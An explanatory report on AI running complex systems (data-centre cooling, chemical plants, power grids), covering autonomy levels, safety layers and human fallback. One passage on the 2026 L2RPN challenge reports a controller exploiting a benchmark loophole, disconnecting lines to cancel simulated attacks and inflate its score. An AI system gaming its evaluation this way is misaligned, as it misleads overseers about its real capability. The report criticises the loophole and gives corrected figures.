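# How far AI can run complex technical and economic systems

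## What it means for AI to run a complex system

A complex system has many interacting parts, and you can't understand how the whole behaves by studying any one of them. Power grids, airports, mobile networks, companies and markets are all examples. People rely heavily on software to run these systems, which now includes AI that learns from data or follows instructions in plain language. How much of this work could AI do with no person making the decisions, and how broad would its abilities have to be? A program that controls one cooling plant superbly may be useless for everything else, so its success is weak evidence that AI could run a company.

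Electricity supply shows how ambiguous the word "run" is. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. According to NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), control software typically collects readings every two to six seconds, computes how far each area is out of balance at least every six seconds, and signals generators to close the gap. Operators also watch the imbalance, and dispatchers make further adjustments by hand. Under NERC's *Standard BAL-005-0* (2005), which NERC has since replaced, people had to take over the balancing if the software stopped working. One could fairly say that software runs the grid while people look after the software, or that people run the grid with a fast tool, and choosing between these descriptions requires more precise terms.

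### Operating, governing and taking part

Operating a system means choosing the actions that keep it working towards a goal someone else has set. Governing it means setting the goals, rules or prices under which others in the system act. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early researcher in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), made much the same distinction in the 1950s. In his scheme, which *Ashby Ch 11* retells in modern form, a regulator holds an outcome at a target despite outside disturbances, and a separate party picks the target. The better the regulator, the more completely that party controls the outcome. Handing the operation of a plant to a very capable AI therefore need not take any power from the plant's owners, and may give them more.

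The word "autonomous" obscures what it means for AI to run a system. SAE International, an engineering association, declines to use it in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for self-driving cars. One reason it gives is that even the most advanced driving systems are not self-governing, since they follow algorithms and obey users' commands.

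Whether a program operates a system or governs it depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A program that sets the prices in one shop operates the shop. If the same program set prices for every shop in a country, everyone else would have to trade at its prices, and it would be governing the market even if its makers described it differently.

Taking part in a system is different from running it. A program that buys and sells shares takes part in a stock market, but even if programs made every trade, somebody would still have to run the exchange and write its rules.

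### The control loop

Every operator, human or machine, works in a loop of measuring the system's state, comparing it with the goal, acting on the difference and measuring again. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives the example of a laboratory water-bath with a thermostat meant to keep the temperature between 36 and 37°C. If somebody lowers a cold flask into the water and the reading drops to 35.5°C, the thermostat switches the heater on. It keeps measuring, and switches the heater off when the reading reaches 37°C. It would act the same way if a cold draught had cooled the water, because it holds no information about the cause. Each new reading gives it a chance to correct its last action. Ashby considered such a device good if nobody could work out from a day's record of the bath's temperature what disturbances had hit it.

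The same loop describes much larger jobs. Conant and Ashby describe an airport control tower this way, with snow, varying demand and mechanical emergencies as the disturbances. The state to measure includes every aircraft's position and remaining fuel. Four things make such a system harder to run than a water-bath.

The parts of a complex system affect one another. A heater and an air conditioner in one room, each with its own thermostat, can work against each other all day even though neither is faulty. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) cautions that a faster response to a disturbance on the power grid is not always better, because the resources responding to it can interact and "bounce" in opposite directions. Ashby held that someone with complete knowledge of the parts and their connections could predict the behaviour of the whole. In practice that knowledge is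 incomplete, and inferring the behaviour of the whole from that of a part becomes less safe as the system gets larger.

Effects also show up late. Suppose the heater warms the bath by 0.3°C a minute and the thermometer shows the temperature of ten minutes ago. When the display reads 37, the water is already at 40. A controller that reacts only to the display will keep overshooting and undershooting the target. To avoid this, it has to predict the effects of its earlier actions that the display doesn't show yet.

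A complex system also has hidden state, meaning facts that matter but that no sensor reports. Ashby thought this unavoidable in very large systems, where either the channels cannot carry all the information or the observer cannot process it all. The operator has to work with partial knowledge, and how much is enough depends on the purpose. Ashby's extreme example reduces an economy to two states, boom and slump, which might be enough to label periods of history but is too coarse for running a factory.

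Last, people respond strategically to a controller's actions, unlike the water in a heating system. A rival shop that sees a price cut may match it, undercut it or wait for the first shop to run out of money, and customers may learn to hold off until the next sale. When this happens, the controller's own actions have made the data it learned from out of date.

### Three ways to choose the action

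A controller can get from a measurement to an action in three main ways, the oldest of which is classical optimisation. Engineers write a mathematical model that sets out the quantities to choose, the limits on them and the cost to minimise. A program called a solver then computes the best choice. If one boiler makes heat at 20 euros per megawatt-hour, up to 60 megawatts, and a second makes it at 50 euros, the cheapest way to supply 100 megawatts is 60 from the first and 40 from the second, for 3,200 euros an hour. Real models have thousands of such quantities, and engineers close the loop by running the solver again with each new measurement. For many kinds of model, the solver can prove that no better answer exists for the model as written. But if the first boiler has a leak that nobody has entered into the model, the answer is wrong.

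In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions, without being given a formula for the best one. It receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. For a cooling plant, the reward might rise as energy use falls and drop sharply whenever a room gets too hot. Trial and error is risky on a working railway, so researchers do much of the training in simulators. AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project listed in the European Commission's CORDIS research database, applies the method to electricity, rail and air traffic networks, which people have traditionally operated and which software can simulate. Its plans range from AI that assists a human operator to "autonomous AI", with human supervision and built-in safety rules even for the latter. Errors in the simulator carry over to the controller, and a badly chosen reward trains the controller to optimise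 for the wrong outcome.

A language-model agent is built on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce more text. Developers give it a goal in words and a set of tools, such as a web browser or an ordering system. The model writes an action, the tool returns a result, and the model uses that result to write the next action. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes new forms of autonomy to this ability to process ordinary language. The same model can do many kinds of task, such as reading a supplier's complaint, checking a delivery and drafting a reply, none of which a boiler solver can do. But an agent is slower than a solver and may take seconds or minutes to make a decision. It also provides no proof that the decision is the best one or even a permitted one. Engineers can combine the approaches, for instance by letting an agent read the emails and call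 a solver for the schedule.

### Levels of autonomy and the operating envelope

A machine's level of autonomy is how much of the loop it has taken over. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. A single scale works poorly when a machine does one part of a job entirely and another part not at all. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A storm-warning service, for example, can fully automate the first two and leave every decision to people. The three researchers also stressed that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. For example, someone who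 used to steer now has to watch the machine, which takes a different skill.

In a reply to fellow researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A level is safest used to describe who does what, not to predict how well the arrangement will work.

SAE International's scale of driving automation treats recovery from trouble as a separate task, and much of the scale depends on who performs it. At levels 1 and 2 the car handles speed, steering or both, while a human driver supervises throughout. At level 3 the car does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over and, for example, bring the car to the roadside if a tyre bursts. At level 4 the people inside are passengers, and the car must reach a safe state by itself. If one computing module fails, a spare takes over. Level 5 is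 the same, but without restrictions on where and when the car can drive itself.

Those restrictions matter as much as the level. SAE calls them the operational design domain, the conditions under which engineers designed the system to function. The plainer term "operating envelope" also applies to systems other than cars, and it includes the conditions under which a system was tested. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. SAE treats level and envelope as separate, and its best illustration is the airport shuttle. Shuttles on enclosed tracks have worked at level 4 for decades, because barriers keep nearly everything unexpected away from them. A level 3 car that drives on open roads in bad weather ranks lower but needs far more capable technology. The term "fully automatic" is therefore not very informative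 unless one also knows which conditions the builders have excluded.

The same goes for language-model agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) ranks them by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the top level, the user is an observer, who can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch. The paper places two existing research systems at this level, Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which carries out machine-learning studies. *Defining AI Agents*, however, citing work from 2025, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The two positions are easier to reconcile given that an agent in Minecraft, like a shuttle on its track, can run unaided because it works within a limited envelope.

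### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby used a counting argument, presented as a game, to explain why a restricted world is so much easier to control. In a table of letters, each row is a disturbance and each column is a response. The controller sees which disturbance has occurred and picks a response, and the letter where the row and column meet is the outcome. The controller wins if that letter is *a*.

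| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | b | a | c |
| Disturbance 2 | a | c | b |
| Disturbance 3 | c | b | a |

With all three responses, the controller can always achieve *a*. Without response 3, disturbance 3 leads to *b* or *c* whatever the controller does. The law of requisite variety generalises this. If each disturbance needs a different response, a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to cancel. With 12 disturbances and 4 responses, it cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below 12 ÷ 4 = 3.

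Passive protection reduces the number of responses a controller needs. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes the law as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V is variety on a logarithmic scale, E is the outcomes, D is the disturbances, R is the responses, and K is the variety a buffer absorbs. Insulation that reduces the 12 disturbances to 4 lets a controller manage with 4 responses. A bacterium survives in quite a complex environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. Engineers can therefore automate a system by giving the controller more responses or by simplifying its environment, and the airport shuttle succeeds mostly because its environment is simple.

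Speed helps too. A thermostat has only two settings, but if it chooses again every minute, it can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of heating in ten minutes. Ashby also applied the law to people. He reckoned that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was that of one man, because one person can take in only so much information (*Ashby Ch 11*). A computer can take in far more, but it can regulate a system only if somebody has installed the sensors and connected it to the controls.

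Meeting the law's minimum does not guarantee success, because the controller must still find the right response. An opponent also makes any gap in the controller's repertoire more damaging. Another of Ashby's tables has five disturbances and four responses, and for one possible target the controller has a successful response to only three of the disturbances. If all five are equally likely, it succeeds 60% of the time. An opponent who has studied the table will always pick one of the other two, which reduces the success rate to zero, so a controller's record against random disturbances such as the weather is a poor guide to how it will do against competitors.

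### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a cooling plant, a fleet of taxis, a shop and an economy.

1. What does the AI decide, and how fast? Setting a valve every few minutes and signing a lease are both decisions, but they call for very different abilities. Speed also limits supervision: nobody can review a choice that takes effect within a second, so people have to set its limits beforehand.

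2. Who sets the goal? Usually the owner, a regulator or a customer does, and the AI operates. If the AI sets targets or prices for others, it has begun to govern.

3. How good is the feedback? A thermometer reports within moments and measures the very thing that matters. The results of a new product may take a year to come in, and by then a dozen other causes have mixed with the decision.

4. What happens outside the operating envelope? The system may stop safely, call for a person or carry on as if nothing had changed. Calling for a person works only if someone is available, alert and still in practice.

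5. Who can stop the system and repair it? Feng and colleagues leave open what should happen after someone presses the off switch, and the answer differs from case to case. A shop can close for the afternoon, while a power grid has to keep working as people take over. Repair is often physical, and an AI that diagnoses a broken pump correctly still needs someone to go and replace it.

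## Cooling data centres and controlling chemical plants

In 2018 Google handed control of cooling at several data centres to software trained on their operating data. In 2022 another machine-learning system began controlling two valves at a Japanese chemical plant. Both systems are narrow, and both adjust physical equipment without a person approving each change.

### A chilled-water plant and its set points

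A chilled-water plant carries heat out of a building with two loops of water. Cold water in the first loop absorbs heat from the building's air. A chiller, in effect a large refrigerator, moves that heat into the second loop, known as the condenser water. Pumps send the condenser water to a cooling tower outdoors, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. In cold weather, some plants can switch off the chillers' compressors and cool the water passively.

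Whoever runs such a plant mostly chooses set points, target values that simple local controllers hold, as a thermostat does. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) lists 12 settings for one plant, including the water temperature at each of three chillers, the flow of condenser water, and how many chillers, towers and pumps to run.

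The best value of one setting depends on the others. Suppose the tower's fans draw 30 kilowatts and the chiller draws 300. Speeding the fans up to 50 kilowatts gives the chiller colder condenser water, so its draw falls to 265 and the total drops from 330 to 315. At 90 kilowatts of fan power, the chiller's draw falls only to 250, and the total climbs to 340. The best fan speed also changes on a humid day, when less water evaporates.

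The best number of chillers to run also depends on the cooling load. In one comparison by Luo and colleagues, running two chillers instead of one wasted energy when the building needed 200 tons of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat) but saved energy at 800 tons. Even if each continuous setting could take only four values, the plant would have about 10 million combinations. Most plants use hand-written rules, called a Sequence of Operations, to choose among them. These rules draw on physics and experience, but it is hard to write rules that come close to the best choice in all weather and at all loads.

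### Google's move from advice to direct control

In 2016 DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought two years earlier, announced that it had cut the cost of cooling Google's data centres by 40%. At that stage its software only made recommendations, and data-centre managers decided whether to act on each one, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

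The operators learned some useful habits from the advice, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators told the developers that following the advice took too much effort and supervision. Google then let the software control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the software reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The software then sends the data centre the combination predicted to use the least energy while meeting the safety constraints.

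Google put a safety layer between this software and the machines. The software first discards any action whose effects it cannot predict with confidence, then checks the rest against limits the operators wrote. A separate control system at the data centre checks the instructions against its own limits, which gives some protection if the first check fails. If the software breaches a constraint anyway, the plant automatically and gradually switches to a neutral state. Operators can end AI control at any time, and the ordinary hand-written rules then take over.

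The data centres used 12% less energy per unit of cooling when direct control began than they had before it, and about 30% less nine months later. Both figures are Google's own and come from a comparison with past performance, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of the gain. Gamble and Gao add that Google deliberately limited the controller to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings for the sake of safety.

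These results are now old. Data Centre Magazine (2026) was still citing the 40% figure in January 2026, but that figure dates from 2016 and is weak evidence of how the system performs today.

### Live trials in two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane provide much better measurements. They tested a similar controller on a university campus and in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the learned controller and Trane's hand-written rules ran the chiller plant on alternate days for three months, so both operated under roughly the same weather and weekly pattern of demand. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's effects would have lingered, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load.

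The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within the comfort and safety limits about as often as the rules did. The rules had been tuned as part of preparing the sites, so the gain over an average plant's rules might be larger. Savings were smaller in hot weather with heavy demand, when the machines run near full capacity and the controller has few options, so a site with long, hot summers might save less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies this work as two field experiments, not a broad, durable rollout.

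The trials also took a great deal of human work. The team had no accurate simulator, and a single plant produces only about 300 readings a day. The plant's historical records were of limited use because the hand-written rules had so often produced the same settings. A neural network trained on those records could predict energy use well from the weather and load without using the set points, so it couldn't help choose them. The team discovered this by changing one setting at a time in the network's input, for instance from two chillers to one, and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. Eventually they trained the network only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from operation under the rules.

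The limits were also difficult to write down. Facility managers could tell by looking whether something was wrong, but they had never had to express every such judgement as a formula. The final list had 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. Some limits conflicted, leaving the controller with no permitted action. When that happened, it returned the plant to the ordinary rules, and the engineers and managers worked out which limits to relax.

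Sensors drifted too. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main one on the supply pipe. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F at the main thermometer, which is sensible as long as the main thermometer is the accurate one.

Engineers did not let the learned model make some of the slower decisions. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, but the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team wrote rules for how many chillers to run. The order in which the chillers take turns can change only every few weeks, and the team left it out of the trial.

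### Two valves at a Japanese chemical plant

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced that AI had autonomously run a chemical plant for 35 days. The AI controlled only two valves on one distillation column, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 Control Global article that Yokogawa sponsored. The plant, in Yokkaichi, belonged to the chemical company JSR at the time and now belongs to ENEOS Materials.

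The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by heating a mixture so that one substance boils off before another. The boiling points are close together, so the liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level to maintain the quality of the product. The column also needs to run on as much waste heat as possible, because steam costs money. These two aims can conflict, and a sudden rain shower can disrupt both. Operators used to adjust the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

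Yokogawa's controller uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement learning algorithm that the company developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The controller learned by trial and error in a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design and data. For the next six months it only made recommendations, which operators reviewed and typed in if they accepted them. The 35-day run under direct control followed, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, says that nobody had to take over during the run and that no product failed its specification.

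Operators were still responsible for monitoring and could stop the AI and return to conventional control. The existing alarms, emergency shut-offs and interlocks (devices that block an action unless certain conditions hold) also stayed in place, and fixed rules limited what the AI could do. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The operators were still nervous. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

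Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller had worked for almost a year, through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C, and that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it. According to Sakura, it had been in routine use for more than four years by 2026, which makes it the best evidence here that a learned controller can stay in use for years.

The savings are less certain. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials claim a 40% cut in steam, but this is relative to what operators had previously used to keep this one column's level steady, not to the plant's total. Neither company explains how it allowed for differences in weather or output, which Luo and colleagues did by alternating days, and no outside body appears to have checked the figure. Yokogawa's accounts also leave it unclear how much retraining the controller needed. In 2023 the company said that the same AI model could remain in use after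 changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but it later said that a new, more stable version came into use in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. These statements could both be true if they refer to different shutdowns.

### The Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger application of FKDPP at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. Several coordinated controllers there run the removal of acid gases, in which a liquid solvent called an amine absorbs gases such as carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide. Steam then heats the amine to drive off the gases so that the plant can reuse the solvent. Yokogawa again trained the controllers in a simulator and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions. It introduced them in three phases, until they controlled the core of the process.

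The company reports using 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, with much less manual intervention. It calls these results initial and doesn't specify which valves or loops were involved, how long the controllers had been running, or what the baseline was. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* repeated the figures in 2026 and described the detailed evaluation as still under way. Until that evaluation is published, Fadhili mainly shows that a large operator was willing to give learned controllers a bigger job, and provides little evidence of how well they do it.

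Yokogawa calls these controllers "AI agents", but they are not based on language models. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a solutions architect at the company, told Control Global that users can add generative AI to get recommendations from their plant data, but cannot yet use it to control equipment directly.

### Why these jobs suit a narrow system

All these controllers have few variables to control and get quick feedback on the results. The Yokkaichi controller adjusts two valves, and Luo's adjusts 12 settings. A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes, so the controller can link the change to its results. The decisions that engineers kept for themselves in the cooling trials were slow to take effect, which suggests that the controllers needed quick feedback to succeed.

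Energy use is also easy to measure with a meter, but it would be a terrible goal on its own, because a controller could minimise it by turning the cooling plant off. People had to write the rest of the goal as limits. The controllers optimise well partly because someone has already turned a facility manager's judgement into numbers.

A safe fallback limits the harm from a controller's mistakes. Luo's controller tried promising but uncertain settings about 5% of the time to learn from them, which would be reckless in a plant that could not return to its ordinary rules. The fallback at Yokkaichi depends more on people, because conventional control there meant operators adjusting the valves by hand. Yokogawa lists as a benefit that highly experienced operators no longer have to do this around the clock, and its customer cites the retirement of such operators as a reason for automating. If nobody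 practises adjusting the valves by hand for ten years, the fallback may be less dependable than it was in 2022.

The software didn't need broad abilities for any of this, because engineers adapted it to each site. The same algorithm can work in different places. FKDPP, for example, has also produced a temperature schedule for a brewery in Kyoto, where the brewmaster reviewed it and set the temperatures by hand. But each new site needs its own simulator or data, its own limits and its own tests. Luo and colleagues found that no off-the-shelf algorithm would work without substantial changes, and they consider reducing the engineering work at each new building an unsolved problem.

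### Comparison with conventional control

An engineer might object that conventional software could do all this just as well. Most industrial plants already use PID control, which adjusts a valve or heater according to the current gap from the target, the gap accumulated over time and how fast the gap is changing. Advanced process control adds a mathematical model that predicts how the plant will respond, and uses those predictions to adjust the targets. Its best-known form is model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly works out the best sequence of actions for the next period.

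The cooling trials do not resolve this objection, because Luo and colleagues compared their controller with hand-written rules, not with model predictive control. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) reports a 22% improvement over a model-based controller, but only in a simulated data centre and against the controller that came with the simulator. Luo and colleagues argue that predictive control requires a detailed physical model of every building, which someone has to create and maintain. That is real work, but their own method also took a lot of specialist work at each site, so it is not obvious which approach takes less.

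The two approaches are also more alike than their names suggest. Luo's controller predicts the results of up to 100,000 candidate settings over the next 15 minutes and usually picks the best. If it used physical equations instead of neural networks, it would look a lot like predictive control. For this sort of reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source that rules out predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's, which is some evidence that Google's system also uses reinforcement learning but doesn't settle the question.

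The objection is weakest at Yokkaichi, where the plant's staff say they had tried and failed to automate the two valves with conventional and advanced process control. Even there, the evidence comes from the vendor and its customer, and a better predictive controller might have succeeded. Fadhili is harder to judge because PID control often performs poorly in acid gas removal, as Imran, Lau and colleagues note in *A Review of Intelligent and Predictive Control Strategies for Process Intensification*. Beating PID control would therefore not show that reinforcement learning beats a good predictive controller.

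ENEOS Materials would probably accept much of the objection. Sakura said his team did not want to replace PID or advanced process control where they already worked well, and looked for a process in which operators still had to intervene often. Much of the butadiene process was already automatic before FKDPP was introduced.

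## Operating an electricity grid

Grid operators have to match electricity supply to demand at every moment because the wires store almost no energy. They also have to keep the current in every line below the level that would overheat it, and keep the voltage within limits at thousands of places at once. If control fails at a cooling plant, the plant can return to its old rules and waste some energy for an afternoon, but a grid has no comparable fallback, and people lose power.

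Engineers divide the work of operating an electricity grid by how quickly each decision has to take effect, and no single program handles all of it. The fastest decisions are the most automated.

| Time scale | Job | Usual method | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Disconnect faulty equipment | Relays with fixed thresholds | Choose the thresholds beforehand |
| Seconds | Balance supply and demand | Feedback control | Watch, and take over if the software stops |
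| Minutes | Set each plant's output, relieve overloaded lines | Optimisation for output, simulation and judgement for much of the rest | Override the solver, switch lines |
| Hours to days | Choose which plants to start and which lines to close for repair | Optimisation with on-off choices, simulated failures | Approve schedules and outages |

### From milliseconds to days

When a tree falls on a power line, the current jumps. A protective relay, a device that monitors the line, detects the jump and opens a circuit breaker, usually within about a tenth of a second. The relay compares a few local measurements with thresholds that engineers set in advance. It has no information about most of the grid, and nobody approves each action.

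An electricity grid has to balance supply and demand from second to second. In Europe the current completes 50 cycles a second, and conventional generators turn in step with it. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. Controllers called governors respond at the power plants by letting in more steam or water. Software in the control centre then sends new signals every few seconds to correct the remaining error, as NERC's account of balancing describes. If the frequency still falls too far, relays disconnect blocks of customers. All of these are feedback loops, like a thermostat, and none needs machine learning.

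On a timescale of minutes, the operator must decide how much each power plant should produce, and many regions use a market for this. Plant owners offer electricity at a price, and a solver finds the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading any line. Suppose a city needs 300 MW. Plants outside the city offer power at €20 per megawatt-hour, plants inside offer it at €60, and the lines into the city can carry 200 MW. The cheapest combination that works is 200 MW from outside and 100 MW from inside, which costs €4,000 + €6,000 = €10,000 an hour. The same calculation produces the prices. Another megawatt of demand in the city would have to be met by a plant inside it, so the price there is €60, while the price outside is €20.

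The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, uses optimisation software to clear its real-time market every five minutes. The resulting prices bind everyone who trades, so the software helps govern the market as well as operate it. But it has very little discretion, because it only applies market rules that regulators have approved.

Some plants take hours to start, so the operator has to choose a day ahead which ones to have ready, a problem called unit commitment. Each plant is either on or off, so 100 plants allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations for a single hour. Solvers avoid checking every combination by discarding whole groups that they can prove won't beat the best schedule found so far. They usually stop once their schedule is provably within a small margin of the best possible one.

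Engineers also plan for failures by simulating the loss of each important piece of equipment in turn. They check that the grid meets a standard known as N-1, under which a grid with N components should survive the loss of any one. Software runs the simulations, but people still choose which unusual cases to study and decide what to do about a bad result.

### When a line trips

Suppose two identical lines run side by side from the cheap plants to a city. Each is rated at 100 MW and carries 60 MW. Lightning strikes one, and its relay disconnects it. Its power shifts to the other line, which now carries 120 MW. The metal takes time to heat up, but the operator may have only minutes before the line sags into a tree or its own relay disconnects it, and the city loses all 120 MW.

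The operator can quickly bring the line back to its rating by shedding load, which means cutting off 20 MW of customers in the city. Redispatch keeps everyone supplied. A plant outside the city reduces its output by 20 MW, and one inside increases its output by the same amount. At the prices above, this costs an extra 20 × 40 = €800 an hour, and it works only if the city plant is already running and can respond in time.

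Switching can cost almost nothing. Suppose the operator can close a breaker to bring into use a longer route with twice the impedance (opposition to alternating current) of the surviving line. Power divides between the routes in inverse proportion to their impedance, so of the 120 MW total, 80 MW stays on the line and 40 MW takes the new route. The extra 40 MW could overload equipment further along.

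The operator could also have prevented the emergency. Two lines carrying 60 MW each are well within their ratings, but the pair fails the N-1 test. The pair would have passed if the operator had limited the total to 100 MW, but that would have meant running the expensive city plant all day to guard against an unlikely failure.

Switching is the hardest of these remedies to compute. A substation can connect its lines in many ways, and the number of possible combinations multiplies with each additional substation. Optimising these connections together with the power plants' output can take too long in an emergency, so researchers have hoped a program could learn good switching decisions in advance.

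### The 2026 Learning to Run a Power Network challenge

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which programs operate a simulated grid. The 2026 edition is named after AI4REALNET, the EU project that also covers rail and air traffic. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries.

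The simulated grid has 118 buses (points where lines, plants and customers connect), 186 lines and 62 generators. The program makes a decision at every five-minute step for a week, 2,016 in total. It has to keep the grid running through changes in demand and weather, planned outages, and surprise "attacks" that disconnect a line for about two hours on average. A line disconnects automatically if it stays overloaded for more than three steps, or immediately if its load exceeds twice the limit. The program can switch lines, rearrange substations, adjust generators' output, use storage, and cut back wind and solar power.

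The controller chooses actions by simulating and comparing them, without a learned decision rule. It collects candidates from a library of 907 substation layouts, a formula that estimates where power would flow after opening a given line, and an optimisation of generation, storage and curtailment. It then simulates the candidates ten minutes ahead with a more detailed model of the grid and compares them by how much they would overload lines, waste renewable power and move generators away from their cheapest settings. In the challenge, 99% of decisions took less than 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds.

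The full controller completed 189 of the 208 simulated weeks in the final test. On 764 scenarios that the team ran itself, it completed 706, while a program that did nothing completed 152. An existing optimiser for generation, storage and curtailment, used alone, completed only 70, because it usually ended up specifying changes that the generators could not deliver. Yet the optimiser is one of the most useful parts of the full controller, which completed only 631 scenarios without it. The full controller simulates the optimiser's proposals before using them, which seems to be why the optimiser helps there.

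Some of the controller's success comes from a loophole in the benchmark's rules. The benchmark cancels an attack on a region if a line the attacker could target there is already disconnected, so the controller keeps one such line disconnected in each of the three regions whenever the grid is not too heavily loaded. This reduced the number of attacks across all 764 weeks from 2,378 to 62. The controller completed 679 weeks instead of 706 when the team stopped it from disconnecting these lines.

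Disconnecting a line doesn't make a storm less likely to damage the region, and it removes a spare path the grid might need. The 679 figure is therefore a better guide to how the controller handles surprise outages, though it may still slightly overstate the controller's ability because a related rule that delays reconnecting lines was active. The loophole was also available in the final test, so the 189 completed weeks probably overstate its ability too.

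Nineteen failures in 208 weeks would be intolerable on a real grid. But the simulated weeks are much harsher than ordinary operation, with an attack due roughly every 32 hours in each region, so the failure rate does not directly predict how often the software would fail on a real grid. The result is good evidence that software can choose sensible switching and dispatch actions within seconds if it has an accurate model of the grid.

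### Why learning added little

Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried learned components in earlier versions. One proposed extra candidate actions, but any improvement was too small for their tests to detect. Another ranked the candidates, but its best version only matched the hand-written ranking. A third chose actions directly, without comparing them in simulation, and performed worse after training than before.

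The likely reason is that simulation already predicts the next ten minutes well. A learned model could still help by predicting an action's longer-term effects, so the team trained models to predict which candidate actions would keep the grid running through outages 40 to 200 steps ahead, or roughly 3 to 17 hours. Given one action that kept the grid running and one that did not, the models ranked the successful action higher only 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Krame Kadurha and colleagues limit their conclusion to the models and data they tried, and they cite an earlier entry that won an L2RPN competition with reinforcement learning.

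Learning also did better than a weaker alternative, doing nothing, in a smaller test. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network by reinforcement learning on a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Out of 100 three-week tests, the grid kept running to the end in 3 with no action, 37 with the network in control, and 59 with a decision tree trained to copy the network. The tree has only 100 possible endpoints, and an engineer can read it as a list of if-then rules.

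The tree could beat the network it copied partly because the network chose its actions with some randomness, while the tree always made the same choice in the same situation. The network mostly used two substation rearrangements, so the tree had little to copy. Reinforcement learning was useful for discovering a strategy that simple rules could then carry out. But Dmitruka and Freivalds compared these controllers only with each other and with doing nothing, so we cannot tell from their study whether learning would beat optimisation combined with simulation. In one test, the tree also briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit, and the researchers recommend separate safety checks before anyone uses it on a real grid.

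### Language models that direct solvers

A general-purpose language model can help run a grid by working out what an engineer is asking, choosing a solver to calculate the power flows, entering the right data and explaining the result. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such systems report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed an explicit check. In one test, on scheduling electric-car charging, an agent that called a solver matched the best possible schedule. A language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much of the drivers' energy demand unmet as the agent did.

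Rojas and colleagues also built an agent to repair simulated grids that would exceed their limits after an equipment failure. Even with access to a solver, it fully repaired only 17 of 39 cases, though it reduced the total violations by about half.

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A user types a request such as "solve IEEE 118", which refers to a standard test grid with 118 buses. One agent calls a solver to find the cheapest safe dispatch, and another simulates the loss of each line and ranks the worst cases. All six language models tested succeeded every time at the dispatch task on this grid. The same conventional solver did the arithmetic each time, so the perfect score mainly shows that the models could call it correctly.

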